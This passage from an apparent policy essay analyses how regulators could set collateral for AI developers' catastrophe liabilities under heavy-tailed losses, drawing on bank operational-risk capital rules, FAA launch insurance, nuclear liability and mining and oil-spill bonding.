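Chen and Wang mention an alternative called Range VaR, which averages the losses between two confidence levels and leaves out those above the upper level. For an alpha of 0.8, the average between 99% and 99.9% is about $26 billion. Raising the upper level to 99.99% gives about $65 billion. Range VaR is always finite, but it depends on how much of the tail the regulator chooses to ignore.

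### Pooling several developers

Insurers rely on pooling, because the total of many independent risks is more predictable than its parts. With very heavy tails, this stops working.

Suppose there are five developers like the illustrative one, and their incidents are independent. Together they average 0.25 incidents a year. The table compares one pooled 99% VaR with the sum of five separate ones.

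| Alpha | Five separate VaRs | One pooled VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11 billion | $5 billion |
| 1.1 | $22 billion | $19 billion |
| 0.8 | $37 billion | $56 billion |

The pooled figure is the separate total multiplied by 5^(1/α − 1), so pooling lowers the VaR when α is above 1 and raises it when α is below 1.

Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, raised the problem for banks, which wanted credit for spreading their operational losses across business lines. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a much stronger result. If independent losses follow the same Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1 or less, sharing them makes each participant more likely to lose more than any given amount above the minimum loss. The result therefore holds at every confidence level and also covers rare disasters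 that cause no loss in most years.

A case with two losses of at least $1 billion each and an alpha of 1 shows why. Each loss has a 10% chance of reaching $10 billion. If two companies each agree to pay half of both losses, a company's share reaches $10 billion whenever either loss is $19 billion or more, because the other is at least $1 billion. The chance of that is 1 − (18/19)², or 10.2%. Other combinations, such as two losses of $12 billion, raise the chance further.

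Sharing losses through mutual insurance makes each company's payments smaller but more frequent. If all five developers pay a fifth of every loss, each faces five times as many incidents at a fifth of the cost. For an alpha of 2, this cuts a developer's chance of having to pay more than $10 billion in a year from 0.05% to 0.01%. For an alpha of 0.8, it raises that chance from about 0.8% to 1.1%.

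Victims can still gain from a pool. Suppose alpha is 0.8 and the five developers post $7.5 billion each. If the accounts are separate, the chance that at least one is too small in a given year is about 4.9%. If the same $37 billion sits in one fund that can pay for any developer's incident, the chance of a shortfall is only about 1.4%. The $56 billion figure is higher because it reduces that chance to 1%. The theorem is therefore a reason for companies to be wary of sharing each other's losses, and for regulators to be wary of offering a discount for pooling, but not a reason to keep the collateral in separate accounts.

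Real developers are neither identical nor independent. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions of the theorem to some losses with different distributions. Independence is a bigger assumption, because several developers could share a flaw.

Shared flaws normally make pooling less useful, but Chen and Wang report that the effect can reverse when losses have an infinite average. If alpha is 0.8 and one flaw always causes five equal losses at once, the pooled VaR is $37 billion, compared with $56 billion for independent losses. The independent figure is higher because five developers have five separate chances of producing the one huge loss that dominates the total.

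### Coherent risk measures

A requirement that rises when risks combine gives companies a reason to split up. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Applied to collateral, they are:

- If one developer's losses are at least as large as another's in every circumstance, it posts at least as much.
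- Adding a certain loss of $1 billion raises the requirement by $1 billion.
- Doubling every loss doubles the requirement.
- The requirement for two risks together is never more than the sum of their separate requirements.

The last property, subadditivity, is the main one that distinguishes CVaR from VaR, as Embrechts and Wang note. VaR can violate it even without a heavy tail, so a developer could avoid posting collateral by splitting its models among subsidiaries. Using CVaR prevents this because it is subadditive.

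A collateral rule should define CVaR as the average loss over the worst 1% of years, because that version is always coherent when the average loss is finite. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several versions of CVaR that agree when losses vary smoothly but can differ when they jump. An AI developer's losses do jump, from nothing in most years to more than $1 billion. For the $50 billion incident that happens once every 200 years, the 99% VaR is zero. Averaging only the losses above zero gives $50 billion, while averaging over the worst 1% of years gives $25 billion.

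When the average loss is infinite, CVaR is infinite too, so it no longer corrects VaR's flaws. It remains subadditive only in a trivial sense, because the CVaR of the pooled losses and the sum of the separate CVaRs are both infinite. Chen and Wang explain that all convex risk measures, including CVaR, give infinite values for such losses. VaR remains finite but penalizes pooling.

Artzner and colleagues also show that any coherent risk measure can be calculated from scenarios. Each scenario is a set of assumptions about how likely different outcomes are. The regulator calculates the average loss under each one and requires collateral equal to the highest. Their paper examined margin systems for exchange-traded derivatives, some of which already used scenarios. A stress-scenario minimum for AI collateral therefore has a good theoretical basis, and it stays finite as long as the average loss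 in every scenario is finite.

### When the shape of the tail is unknown

Assuming a lighter tail doesn't necessarily solve these problems if the spread of the losses must also be estimated from the data. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman asked how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit in the future. They would give up more if they expected to be poorer by then. Under the assumption he thought most plausible, a fall in consumption to a tenth of today's level makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable.

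If consumption growth follows a bell curve with a known spread, extreme collapses are so unlikely that the average value of the extra unit is finite. But if people have to estimate the spread from past data, they should allow for the chance that it is larger than it looks. They can do this with Student's t-distribution, which is close to the bell curve in the middle but has much heavier tails. As collapses get worse, their probability then shrinks too slowly to offset the rising value of an extra unit, so the average is infinite however many observations people have.

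The same mathematics applies to collateral. Modellers often assume that the logarithm of a loss follows a bell curve, which gives a finite average loss in dollars. If a regulator instead estimates the curve's spread from data and allows for uncertainty in that estimate, as Weitzman does, the logarithm follows a t-distribution and the average loss is infinite.

Uncertainty about alpha has a similar effect. If the regulator assigns a 90% probability to an alpha of 2 and a 10% probability to an alpha of 0.8, the 99.9% VaR is about $12 billion, not far above the $7.1 billion for an alpha of 2. But the CVaR is infinite, and would be even if the chance of the heavier tail were one in a million.

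The economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and preferences. Weitzman concedes part of this in his own paper. If people rule out very large spreads strongly enough in advance, the answer is finite, though it then depends on how they ruled them out. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particulars.

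A regulator's estimate of the collateral needed depends on assumptions about events nobody has observed, even if losses can't be infinite.

### Capping the loss

One objection is that no loss is really infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, argue that a company can't lose more than its entire value, and that risk estimates should use this limit.

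They are right that a limit exists, and it makes CVaR finite. Suppose that the regulator counts every loss above a chosen cap as if it equalled the cap. For the illustrative developer with an alpha of 0.8, the 99% CVaR in billions of dollars is then:

CVaR ≈ 25 × cap^0.2 − 30

The results for all three tails are:

| Cap on one incident | α = 2 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4.4 billion | $16 billion | $33 billion |
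| $1 trillion | $4.5 billion | $22 billion | $70 billion |
| $10 trillion | $4.5 billion | $28 billion | $128 billion |
| None | $4.5 billion | $47.5 billion | Infinite |

The cap hardly matters when alpha is 2, but it largely determines the requirement when alpha is 0.8. It also matters when alpha is 1.1, as the middle column shows. The average loss is then finite, but about $20 billion of the uncapped figure of $47.5 billion comes from the part of losses beyond $10 trillion. A regulator should therefore apply a cap, or at least test the effect of one, even when its best estimate of alpha is above 1.

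Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, offer a more refined method than cutting off the tail. They use a logarithm to transform the bounded losses so that they have no upper limit, fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the transformed data, and then convert the results back to the original scale. This avoids a sudden break at the upper limit, but the analyst must still supply that limit.

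A bank measuring its own losses can find that limit easily, because its owners can't lose more than the bank is worth. But a company's worth is the wrong limit for harm to the public. If the illustrative developer had $10 billion of assets and the regulator used that as the cap, the 99% CVaR for an alpha of 0.8 would be $9.7 billion. The calculation would leave out any harm the developer couldn't pay for, which is the harm that makes it judgment-proof.

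Weitzman anticipated the argument for a cap and set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilization. If they value survival at 100 times their yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level. If they value it at 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption at the lower minimum is worth about 100 times as much as at the higher one. Setting a minimum removes the infinity, but the result then depends on a number nobody knows how to choose. He thought a bound solved the problem only where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage.

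Capping losses doesn't restore the benefits of pooling either. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the pooling result to some bounded losses. In the example of five developers, a cap of $1 trillion per incident leaves the $37 billion and $56 billion figures unchanged, because both are far below the cap.

Despite all this, a capped CVaR is probably the best available formula. It stays finite and falls when the developer reduces its incident rate. It is also less sensitive to alpha when the cap is low: the requirement varies about sevenfold across the three tails with a $100 billion cap, compared with almost thirtyfold with a $10 trillion cap. But the regulator should choose the cap openly as a matter of policy, by deciding how large a disaster the fund should help pay for. It should also publish the requirement for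 several values of alpha and several caps, so that nobody mistakes any single figure for a measurement.

### Extinction

Human extinction, the most extreme loss, needs separate treatment because collateral can't compensate anyone for it. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no victims to claim, no court to make an award and no custodian to pay it.

Including human extinction in the formula would also overwhelm every other risk. At an illustrative $10 million per death, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance each year would add $80 billion to the average yearly loss and $8 trillion to the 99% CVaR, more than any developer could post. A one-in-a-billion chance would add only $8 billion to the CVaR, and nobody can tell the two probabilities apart.

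Counting extinction in the requirement would not deter dangerous work through the threat of losing the collateral, because the developer's owners would be dead too. A large requirement might discourage a company from building the model at all, but it would then act as a ban or a tax, which a government could impose directly.

The calculation leaves out extinction because collateral is the wrong tool for preventing it, not because it is unimportant. Prevention has to depend on rules about which systems developers may build and how they must control them.

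The same reasoning suggests an upper limit for the cap. Collateral is useful only after disasters that leave people able to claim, institutions able to pay them, and markets where the custodian can sell the assets. A pandemic that killed a million people would probably meet those conditions, but one that killed half the world's population might not, even though billions of survivors would need help.

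## Testing the model: what bank operational-risk capital showed

A regulator that publishes requirements for several tail indices and caps still has to choose one requirement, so it needs a way to decide which model to trust. Banks assess models of trading losses by backtesting, which means comparing a model's past loss estimates with the losses that followed.

### How banks backtest a trading model

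Every trading day, the model estimates a one-day 99% VaR. A loss larger than the estimate is a breach (regulators call it an exception). A correct model should have a breach on about one day in 100, which is two or three times in a 250-day trading year.

The test uses one-day losses because traders change their positions too much over ten days for the comparison to mean much. The bank counts breaches twice, once with its actual profit or loss and once with what it would have made or lost by keeping the previous evening's positions. The higher count is the official one, so fees and lucky trades during the day can't hide a bad model.

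The Basel Committee introduced this kind of test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The current rules sort a year's results into three zones. The last three columns give the chance that a model lands in each zone if it really covers 99%, 98% or 95% of days.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | 99% | 98% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
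| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 19.0% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 80.5% |

The probabilities come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which explains why there are three zones instead of a single pass mark. Failing every model with five or more breaches would reject about one accurate model in nine, and would still accept 44% of models that cover only 98% of days and so have twice as many breaches as they should. In the amber zone, the supervisor asks for more information and raises the bank's capital requirement. In the red zone, the increase is automatic, and the supervisor may stop the bank from using the model.

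A bank needs a year of test results before its supervisor will approve a trading model. Trading desks are also tested individually, and according to the Basel Committee, a desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99% VaR in a year must switch to a standard formula.

Firms must also test their initial margin models, but the Basel Committee's margin standard sets no zones or pass marks.

The committee chose the amber multipliers to restore a weak model to 99% coverage. Five breaches in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If losses follow a bell curve, the 99% loss is only about 1.14 times the 98% loss. For the illustrative AI developer with a tail index of 0.8, the same correction would multiply the collateral by about 2.4.

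### A one-year estimate gives one result a year

A one-year VaR produces one result a year, so it would take 250 years to collect as many results as a daily trading model produces in one. Suppose an AI developer's losses stay within its 99% collateral requirement for ten years. If the model is right, the chance of this is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. If the collateral covers only 95% of years, the chance is still 60%. A regulator who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the probability that the model is right at 60%, up from 50%. With daily data, a model that covered only 95% of days would have had a 0.5% chance of reaching the green zone in its first year.

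A regulator would need 59 years without a breach to reject 95% coverage at the usual 5% significance level. A single breach is more informative, but it would mean that a catastrophe had already used up the collateral. The chance of exactly one breach in ten years is 9% if the model is right and 32% if its coverage is only 95%, so seeing one would cut the probability that the model is right from 50% to about 22%.

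Five developers observed for ten years would provide 50 results. The chance of a clean record would be 61% if the models were right and 8% if their true coverage were 95%. That would be useful evidence if the developers' risks were independent, but they probably aren't. The regulator would also have revised its model many times in those ten years, and results from the old versions would be weak evidence about the new one.

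CVaR is even harder to test, because counting breaches doesn't measure how large they are. Banks now calculate trading capital from a 97.5% CVaR, but the bank-wide backtest still counts breaches of a 99% VaR.

A regulator can test parts of an AI catastrophe model sooner. The Basel Committee describes a similar check for banks, which compare their models' forecasts for individual market prices with the actual prices. An AI catastrophe model might predict 20 serious intrusions by AI agents a year. If there were 45, the prediction would almost certainly be wrong, since independent intrusions averaging 20 a year would reach 45 or more in only about one year in a million. But a model that predicted the number of intrusions correctly could still be badly wrong about how many become disasters.

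### The Advanced Measurement Approach

Regulators have already tried to set a financial requirement from a one-year model of rare, heavy-tailed losses. Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, required banks to hold capital against operational risk, which is the risk of losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures, human error and outside events such as natural disasters. Operational losses resemble an AI developer's liabilities more closely than market losses do. They have no daily price, a few huge ones account for much of the total, and the company's own conduct affects how often they happen.

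Under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a bank could use its own model to calculate operational-risk capital if its supervisor gave permission. The rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, required the bank to capture severe losses and meet a standard comparable to a one-year VaR at 99.9%. They did not specify a method or a probability distribution.

#### From loss records to a capital figure

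The usual method, the loss distribution approach, is the frequency and severity calculation that insurers use. The bank runs it separately for each type of loss, such as external fraud or disputes with clients, and takes the 99.9% VaR. Under the AMA, it had to add these figures together unless it could convince its supervisor that its correlation estimates were sound.

A hypothetical bank has recorded 100 lawsuits in five years, with a median cost of €100,000. It assumes that the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those logarithms is 2, the 99.9% VaR is about €250 million. But with only 100 losses, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 1.7 to 2.3, which gives a VaR between about €90 million and €730 million.

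That eightfold range comes entirely from estimating one number, assuming the bank uses the right shape of distribution, knows the median exactly and faces no change in its legal risks.

#### Four kinds of evidence

Banks could not rely on their own records alone, because few had suffered the kind of loss that a 99.9% estimate is about. The rules required four kinds of evidence:

- **Internal losses.** A bank needed at least five years of its own data, or three when it first adopted the method.
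- **External losses.** It also used public records or data pooled with other banks, and had to judge how far a loss at another firm applied to its own business.
- **Scenarios.** Managers and risk experts estimated plausible severe losses, sometimes directly as the parameters of a distribution.
- **Business and control factors.** Adjustments reflected changes such as faster growth or better controls, which past losses would not show.

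The rules let each bank decide how much weight to give each kind. They also let banks give scenarios a larger part when a business line had a heavy tail and few recorded losses, since the loss data could then be unreliable. The capital figure therefore depended most on judgment for the largest losses, and two careful banks with the same history could reach quite different answers.

### Misconduct after 2008

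The largest operational losses of the following years came from misconduct. In August 2014, for example, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle US claims over mortgages and mortgage securities. Some of the conduct took place at Countrywide and Merrill Lynch before Bank of America bought them, so a model fitted only to the bank's own earlier losses would have missed it.

Other banks' losses would not have given much warning either, because many banks had sold similar securities in the same years and the claims arrived together, after the damage was done. Claims against AI developers could also arrive together if their systems shared a flaw.

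A settlement of that size doesn't prove that a 99.9% model was wrong. To test one, a supervisor would have to compare the loss with the capital the model had required beforehand, and it isn't obvious which date to use. The securities dated from before the crisis, and the bank paid in 2014. Current Basel rules require banks to record when a loss event happened, when they discovered it and when it reached their accounts. An AI regulator would need the same three dates, because claims over a stolen AI model could also take years to settle.

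Marsh's *The Basel Committee's New Approach to Operational Risk Capital in Banks* (2016) quotes the committee as wanting to address "insufficient capital levels for some banks".

### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). The committee concluded that the method's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had made requirements hard to compare between banks and eroded confidence in the capital ratios that depended on them.

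Capital requirements can reasonably differ between banks because some banks are riskier than others. Giulio Mignola and Roberto Ugoccioni of Intesa Sanpaolo and Eric Cope of Credit Suisse made this argument in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach for Operational Risk* (2016). They compared two banks of similar size with loss profiles at opposite extremes. The riskier bank needed more than 30 times as much capital as the other under a VaR model, but at most 50% more under the committee's draft formula. They took this as evidence that the formula barely responded to risk.

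They also simulated ten years of losses for a range of invented but realistic banks. They ran a simple model and the draft formula on each set of losses, and the model's results generally varied less. The formula's implied confidence level ranged from about 99% to more than 99.9999%, so some banks would have held far too much capital and others too little.

However, the simulated test was easier than the task banks faced. The losses came from a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithms follow a bell curve), and the model fitted a lognormal distribution to them, so the model always assumed the right shape. Real banks had to guess the shape, and the committee complained that they did so in too many different ways. If one bank's model requires 30 times as much capital as another's, a supervisor can't easily tell how much of the gap comes from risk and how much from the choice of model.

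### The formula that replaced them

The final version, agreed in December 2017, starts from the size of the bank's business. The business indicator is a measure built from interest, fees, trading results and other items in the bank's accounts, averaged over three years. The bank then applies rates that work like income tax bands: 12% on the first €1 billion, 15% on the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% on anything above that. In the example in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, a bank with an indicator of €35 billion has a size component of:

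€1 billion × 12% + €29 billion × 15% + €5 billion × 18% = €5.37 billion

For banks above €1 billion, a loss multiplier then raises or lowers this amount according to the bank's losses over the past ten years:

Loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly losses ÷ size component)^0.8)

The multiplier is 1 when 15 times the average yearly loss equals the size component. For the bank in the example, that happens when losses average about €358 million a year. The other rows of this table show how slowly the multiplier moves away from 1.

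| Average yearly losses | Loss multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €2.9 billion |
| €358 million | 1.00 | €5.4 billion |
| €716 million | 1.24 | €6.7 billion |
| €1.36 billion | 1.53 | €8.2 billion |

The last row adds a single €10 billion settlement to a bank that otherwise loses €358 million a year. The bank's capital requirement rises by less than €3 billion, and the increase disappears when the settlement drops out of the ten-year window.

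The formula also does not account for how losses are distributed. About 7,000 frauds of €50,000 each per year and one €3.6 billion lawsuit in ten years produce the same average loss, and so the same capital. The 2016 draft gave extra weight to losses above €10 million and €100 million, but the final version counts every euro of recorded loss equally. That would be a serious weakness for an AI regulator concerned mainly with rare, huge losses.

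National regulators may set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, which removes past losses from the calculation. The trade magazine article *U-turn on SMA comparability sparks anger* reports that some bankers despaired at the committee's retreat from a formula that responded to risk.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The new standard has been part of the Basel rulebook since January 2023. The EU's revised capital regulation stopped banks from using internal models to set their minimum capital for operational risk, and regulators deleted references to the AMA from their rules on model approvals, as A&O Shearman's *EBA final report on amendments to ITS on internal model authorisations under CRR* (2025) explains.

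The United States has moved more slowly. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* says that the largest US banks still calculate operational risk under the older, AMA-based framework. In March 2026, regulators proposed to replace it with a formula using figures from banks' financial statements. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) notes that the proposal, unlike a 2023 version, has no loss multiplier. Operational losses would count only as one item in the measure of business size. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

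At least one of the regulators replacing the models has doubts about the replacement. Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said in March that he doubted whether regulators could "accurately measure operational risk through a complex, standardized formula". National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that he asked for comments on a simpler approach.

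### What the models were good for

The models' defenders say abolishing them discarded something useful. *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* acknowledges that the AMA had well-documented problems but reports practitioners' view that the evidence did not support scrapping it. Mignola and colleagues mainly object that the new formula breaks the link between managers' actions and the bank's required capital. A bank that halves its fraud losses gets only a modest reduction in required capital, and none where the multiplier is fixed at 1.

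The AMA also required banks to record every loss above a low threshold, commonly around €10,000, and sort it by cause. An independent risk team had to run the system, auditors had to review it, and senior managers received regular reports. Banks also had to use the results to give each business line an incentive to improve its controls.

Banks have kept up some of this modelling even though no rule directly rewards it. *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024), from the banking industry association ORX, finds that many banks see an opportunity to adapt their old models for everyday risk management. This is fairly good evidence that the models had some value beyond lowering the capital requirement. It isn't conclusive, because a lower estimate could still save banks money. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks also reuse the models in discussions about the extra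 capital that supervisors set for each bank.

For AI, this suggests requiring developers to build catastrophe models even if the regulator doesn't use them to set the collateral. A developer that has to estimate the risk of model-weight theft must at least find out who has access to the weights and how often people try to steal them.

### The incentive to find a cheaper model

A bank that is allowed to choose its own model has a financial reason to choose one that gives a low figure, and it can do so without falsifying anything. Suppose an AI developer commissions five honest, independent estimates of the collateral it should post, each equally likely to be too high or too low, and submits the lowest. There is a 97% chance (1 − ½⁵) that the submitted figure is too low. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, the lowest of the five will usually be less than a third of the right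 amount.

Banks appear to respond to this incentive in trading, where backtests can reveal it. In 2017, the finance researchers Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that when a bank's equity fell, its trading losses exceeded its own value-at-risk (VaR) estimate more often in the next quarter. Banks seemed to understate their risk most when extra capital would have been hardest to raise. Nobody could run the same study on a 99.9% one-year model, because there would be almost no breaches to count.

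The evidence is weaker for operational risk. Federal Financial Analytics' *Operational Risk-Based Capital* (2016) forecast that the draft formula would raise requirements at most large US banks, and more steeply at European ones. Those increases could mean that banks had chosen models that kept their capital low, or that the committee had set the formula's rates too high. Differences between banks don't prove manipulation either, since honest modellers with little data would also disagree.

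An AI regulator can guard against the problem without settling that question. It can commission the estimates itself and announce how it will combine them before it sees the results. If it lets developers submit their own models, it should require them to submit every version they tried, including those that gave higher figures. Derivatives rules ban switching between a model and the margin schedule for the same reason. A minimum collateral requirement that doesn't depend on any model would limit the damage if the regulator approved a bad one.

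Supervisors should also refuse to reward missing data. Under the current Basel standard, a bank whose loss records fall short must hold capital at least equal to its full size component, so it can't get a discount by failing to record its losses. An equivalent rule for AI would give no collateral reduction to a developer with poor incident logs, however few incidents it reports.

A collateral rule for AI developers should not copy the loss multiplier, at least for now. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so every developer's recorded losses over ten years would be at or near zero. The Basel formula would then give a multiplier of about 0.54 and cut every developer's collateral by about 46%, even though a clean ten-year record is weak evidence of safety.

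## Setting the amount without a loss model

Regulators in several industries make companies prove they can pay for a rare disaster, and they choose the amount without fitting a model to past losses. They simulate the accident, ask insurers how much they will cover, look the amount up in a table, or estimate the worst case. An AI regulator that didn't trust its estimate of the tail of the loss distribution could borrow any of these methods.

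### Commercial space launches

Companies need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch rockets from the United States, and the FAA sets how much insurance they must carry for harm to the public. This amount, called the maximum probable loss, is the largest loss "reasonably expected to result" from the launch (eCFR, *Definitions*). A loss to third parties counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. For government property the threshold is 1 in 100,000, because the government accepts more risk than uninvolved members of the public do (FAA, 2021).

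The maximum probable loss is therefore a VaR, with a single launch as the horizon and a confidence level of 99.99999%. At 200 launches a year, claims would exceed it about once in 50,000 years if the calculations were right.

For each launch, the FAA simulates thousands of accidents, covering every moment at which the rocket could fail and every way it could behave afterwards. A computer predicts where each fragment would land and counts the casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries. Each simulated accident also has a probability. Adding up the probabilities of all the accidents with at least 10 casualties gives the chance of 10 or more, and so on for every other number. For an invented launch, the results might look like this, with each casualty valued at $3 million:

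| Casualties | Chance of at least this many | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 | $3 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | $30 million |
| 40 | 1 in 10 million | $120 million |
| 100 | 1 in 200 million | $300 million |

The company would need $120 million of cover for casualties. The FAA draws a similar curve for property damage.

Until 2015, the FAA used a cruder rule. It estimated how many unsheltered people the debris would hit, multiplied by 1.5 to allow for fires and collapsing buildings, valued each casualty at $3 million, and added 50% for property damage. If the estimate was 20 people hit, the company needed $135 million. The rule was simple and usually cautious, but it didn't match the real risks well, and it worked badly for small rockets launched from remote areas.

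#### Why the method suits rockets

The FAA bases its simulations on the planned trajectory, how the rocket would break up, how many people live underneath and how well different buildings would protect them. Companies already submit most of this information for their safety review. The simulations don't need a record of past casualties, and when the FAA wrote its report, no launch or re-entry had ever caused a third-party casualty.

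Nobody has equivalent information about an AI model. Engineers can't list every way it might fail, and the damage often depends on what a thief or customer does with it. A launch is also short. Under eCFR's *Determination of maximum probable loss*, the FAA issues its figure within 90 days of receiving the necessary information and can amend it until the licensed activity ends. An AI model may stay in use for years, in ways its developer didn't foresee.

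The threshold would be unworkable for heavy-tailed losses. For one year of the illustrative developer's incidents, a 1-in-10-million threshold gives a VaR of about $700 billion if the tail index is 2, $150 trillion if it is 1.1 and $13 quadrillion if it is 0.8. This problem doesn't arise for rockets because debris can hit only the people and buildings near where it falls.

#### The cap and the record

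Whatever the simulations show, the FAA can't require more than $500 million of third-party cover, or more than the world insurance market offers at reasonable cost if that is less. An early licence for prototypes of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, required $198 million for test flights and $300 million for activities before launch, according to Business Insurance's *SpaceX insurance skyrockets*. FAA's later *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) required $500 million for Starship flights and $48 million for preparations on the ground. Since the flight figure equals the cap, the calculated loss may have been higher, in which case the cap set the amount.

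The FAA has been slow to update its assumptions. It chose $3 million per casualty in 1988, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident. A study it commissioned in 2015 suggested roughly doubling the figure, and by 2021 officials favoured $5 million. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the FAA in *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) for improving its simulations without reconsidering the 1-in-10-million threshold. In 2024 an industry committee proposed relaxing the threshold to 1 in 1 million, which would cut the casualty cover in the example from $120 million to $30 million. GAO still lists the review of the threshold as unfinished. An AI rule should adjust its dollar amounts for inflation automatically and set a date for reviewing everything else.

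### Nuclear power

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 governs liability for accidents at US nuclear plants. It requires the operator of a large reactor to buy as much primary liability insurance as private insurers will sell at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. This rule sets the amount of coverage without requiring an estimate of an accident's probability or cost.

Primary liability insurance for a nuclear site is now $500 million, however many reactors the site has, and other operators share costs above that amount. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* raised the amount from $450 million in January 2024, and eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* confirmed the current figure in August 2026.

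The required amount almost automatically matches the most cover that insurers offer. InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability* (2017) reproduces the rule behind the previous increase. In June 2016, American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells this cover, told the commission that its limit would rise from $375 million to $450 million. The commission raised the requirement to match, without asking for public comments, because it had no discretion under the law.

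With this method, regulators and operators don't have to argue about probabilities, and operators never face a requirement they can't meet. But the amount isn't based on the damage an accident could do, and it hasn't kept up with inflation. Insurers had $140 million available for the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which is worth more than $600 million today.

That $140 million was enough. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Insurers also gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days. But the reactor's containment held and little radiation escaped, so the accident didn't test whether the cover would be enough for a major release. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the current $500 million as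 a limit for the lifetime of the site, so one large claim could leave little for the next.

A similar rule for AI would produce very little money at first. OpenAI has reportedly been able to buy about $300 million of cover, roughly a seventh of the illustrative developer's lowest 99% VaR of $2.2 billion. The rule could still be a useful first instalment, because developers could comply quickly and the amount would rise as insurers became more confident.

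#### The formula for smaller reactors

Smaller power reactors follow a formula that is closer to what an AI regulator needs. It multiplies a measure of the hazard by a measure of how many people are exposed:

Cover = $185 × thermal power in kilowatts × population factor

The population factor ranges from 1 to 2. To find it, the operator draws a circle around the reactor whose radius in miles is the square root of the reactor's power in megawatts. The operator divides the population of each town in the circle by the square of the town's distance from the reactor, then adds up the results. A total of 1,000 or less gives a factor of 1, and a total above 9,000 gives a factor of 2.

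A 200-megawatt reactor has a base amount of $37 million and a circle with a radius of about 14 miles. If the circle contains a town of 20,000 people four miles away and one of 50,000 people five miles away, the total is 20,000/4² + 50,000/5² = 3,250. The factor for that total is 1.4, so the operator needs $51.8 million of cover.

The formula never requires more than $74 million, but a plant that can generate 100 megawatts of electricity or more needs $500 million. This jump is a weakness because it gives an operator planning a plant of about that size a strong reason to stay just below 100 megawatts. The $74 million cap is also probably a holdover, since American Nuclear Insurers lists the same figure among its early policy limits.

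### Oil spills, mines and waste sites

US law sets financial requirements for oil tankers by size. Under the original terms of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the owner of a large tanker had to show it could pay $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume), or $120 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The Exxon Valdez, a tanker of roughly that size, ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Exxon spent about $2 billion on the clean-up. Congress later raised the rate. Tonnage is easy to check and hard to fake, but the cost of a spill also depends on where it happens.

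For offshore wells, the amount ranges from $35 million to $150 million, depending on how much oil could escape in the worst case. The Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 cost BP about $65 billion, more than 400 times the top amount. BP could pay because it was one of the largest companies in the world, but a small operator would have gone bankrupt.

Operators of mines and hazardous waste sites usually post an amount based on estimated cleanup costs. For waste sites, federal rules require operators to assume that the site closes when closure would be most expensive and that an outside contractor does the work. Both assumptions make sense because a bankrupt operator won't do the work itself or choose a convenient time to close.

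The estimate can still be far too low. When the company running the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, the state held a bond of about $5 million, and the clean-up cost more than $150 million. The bond was mainly for restoring the land after an orderly closure, but the mine was leaking contaminated water that needed treatment for years. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it based collateral on the cost of withdrawing a model and compensating its customers.

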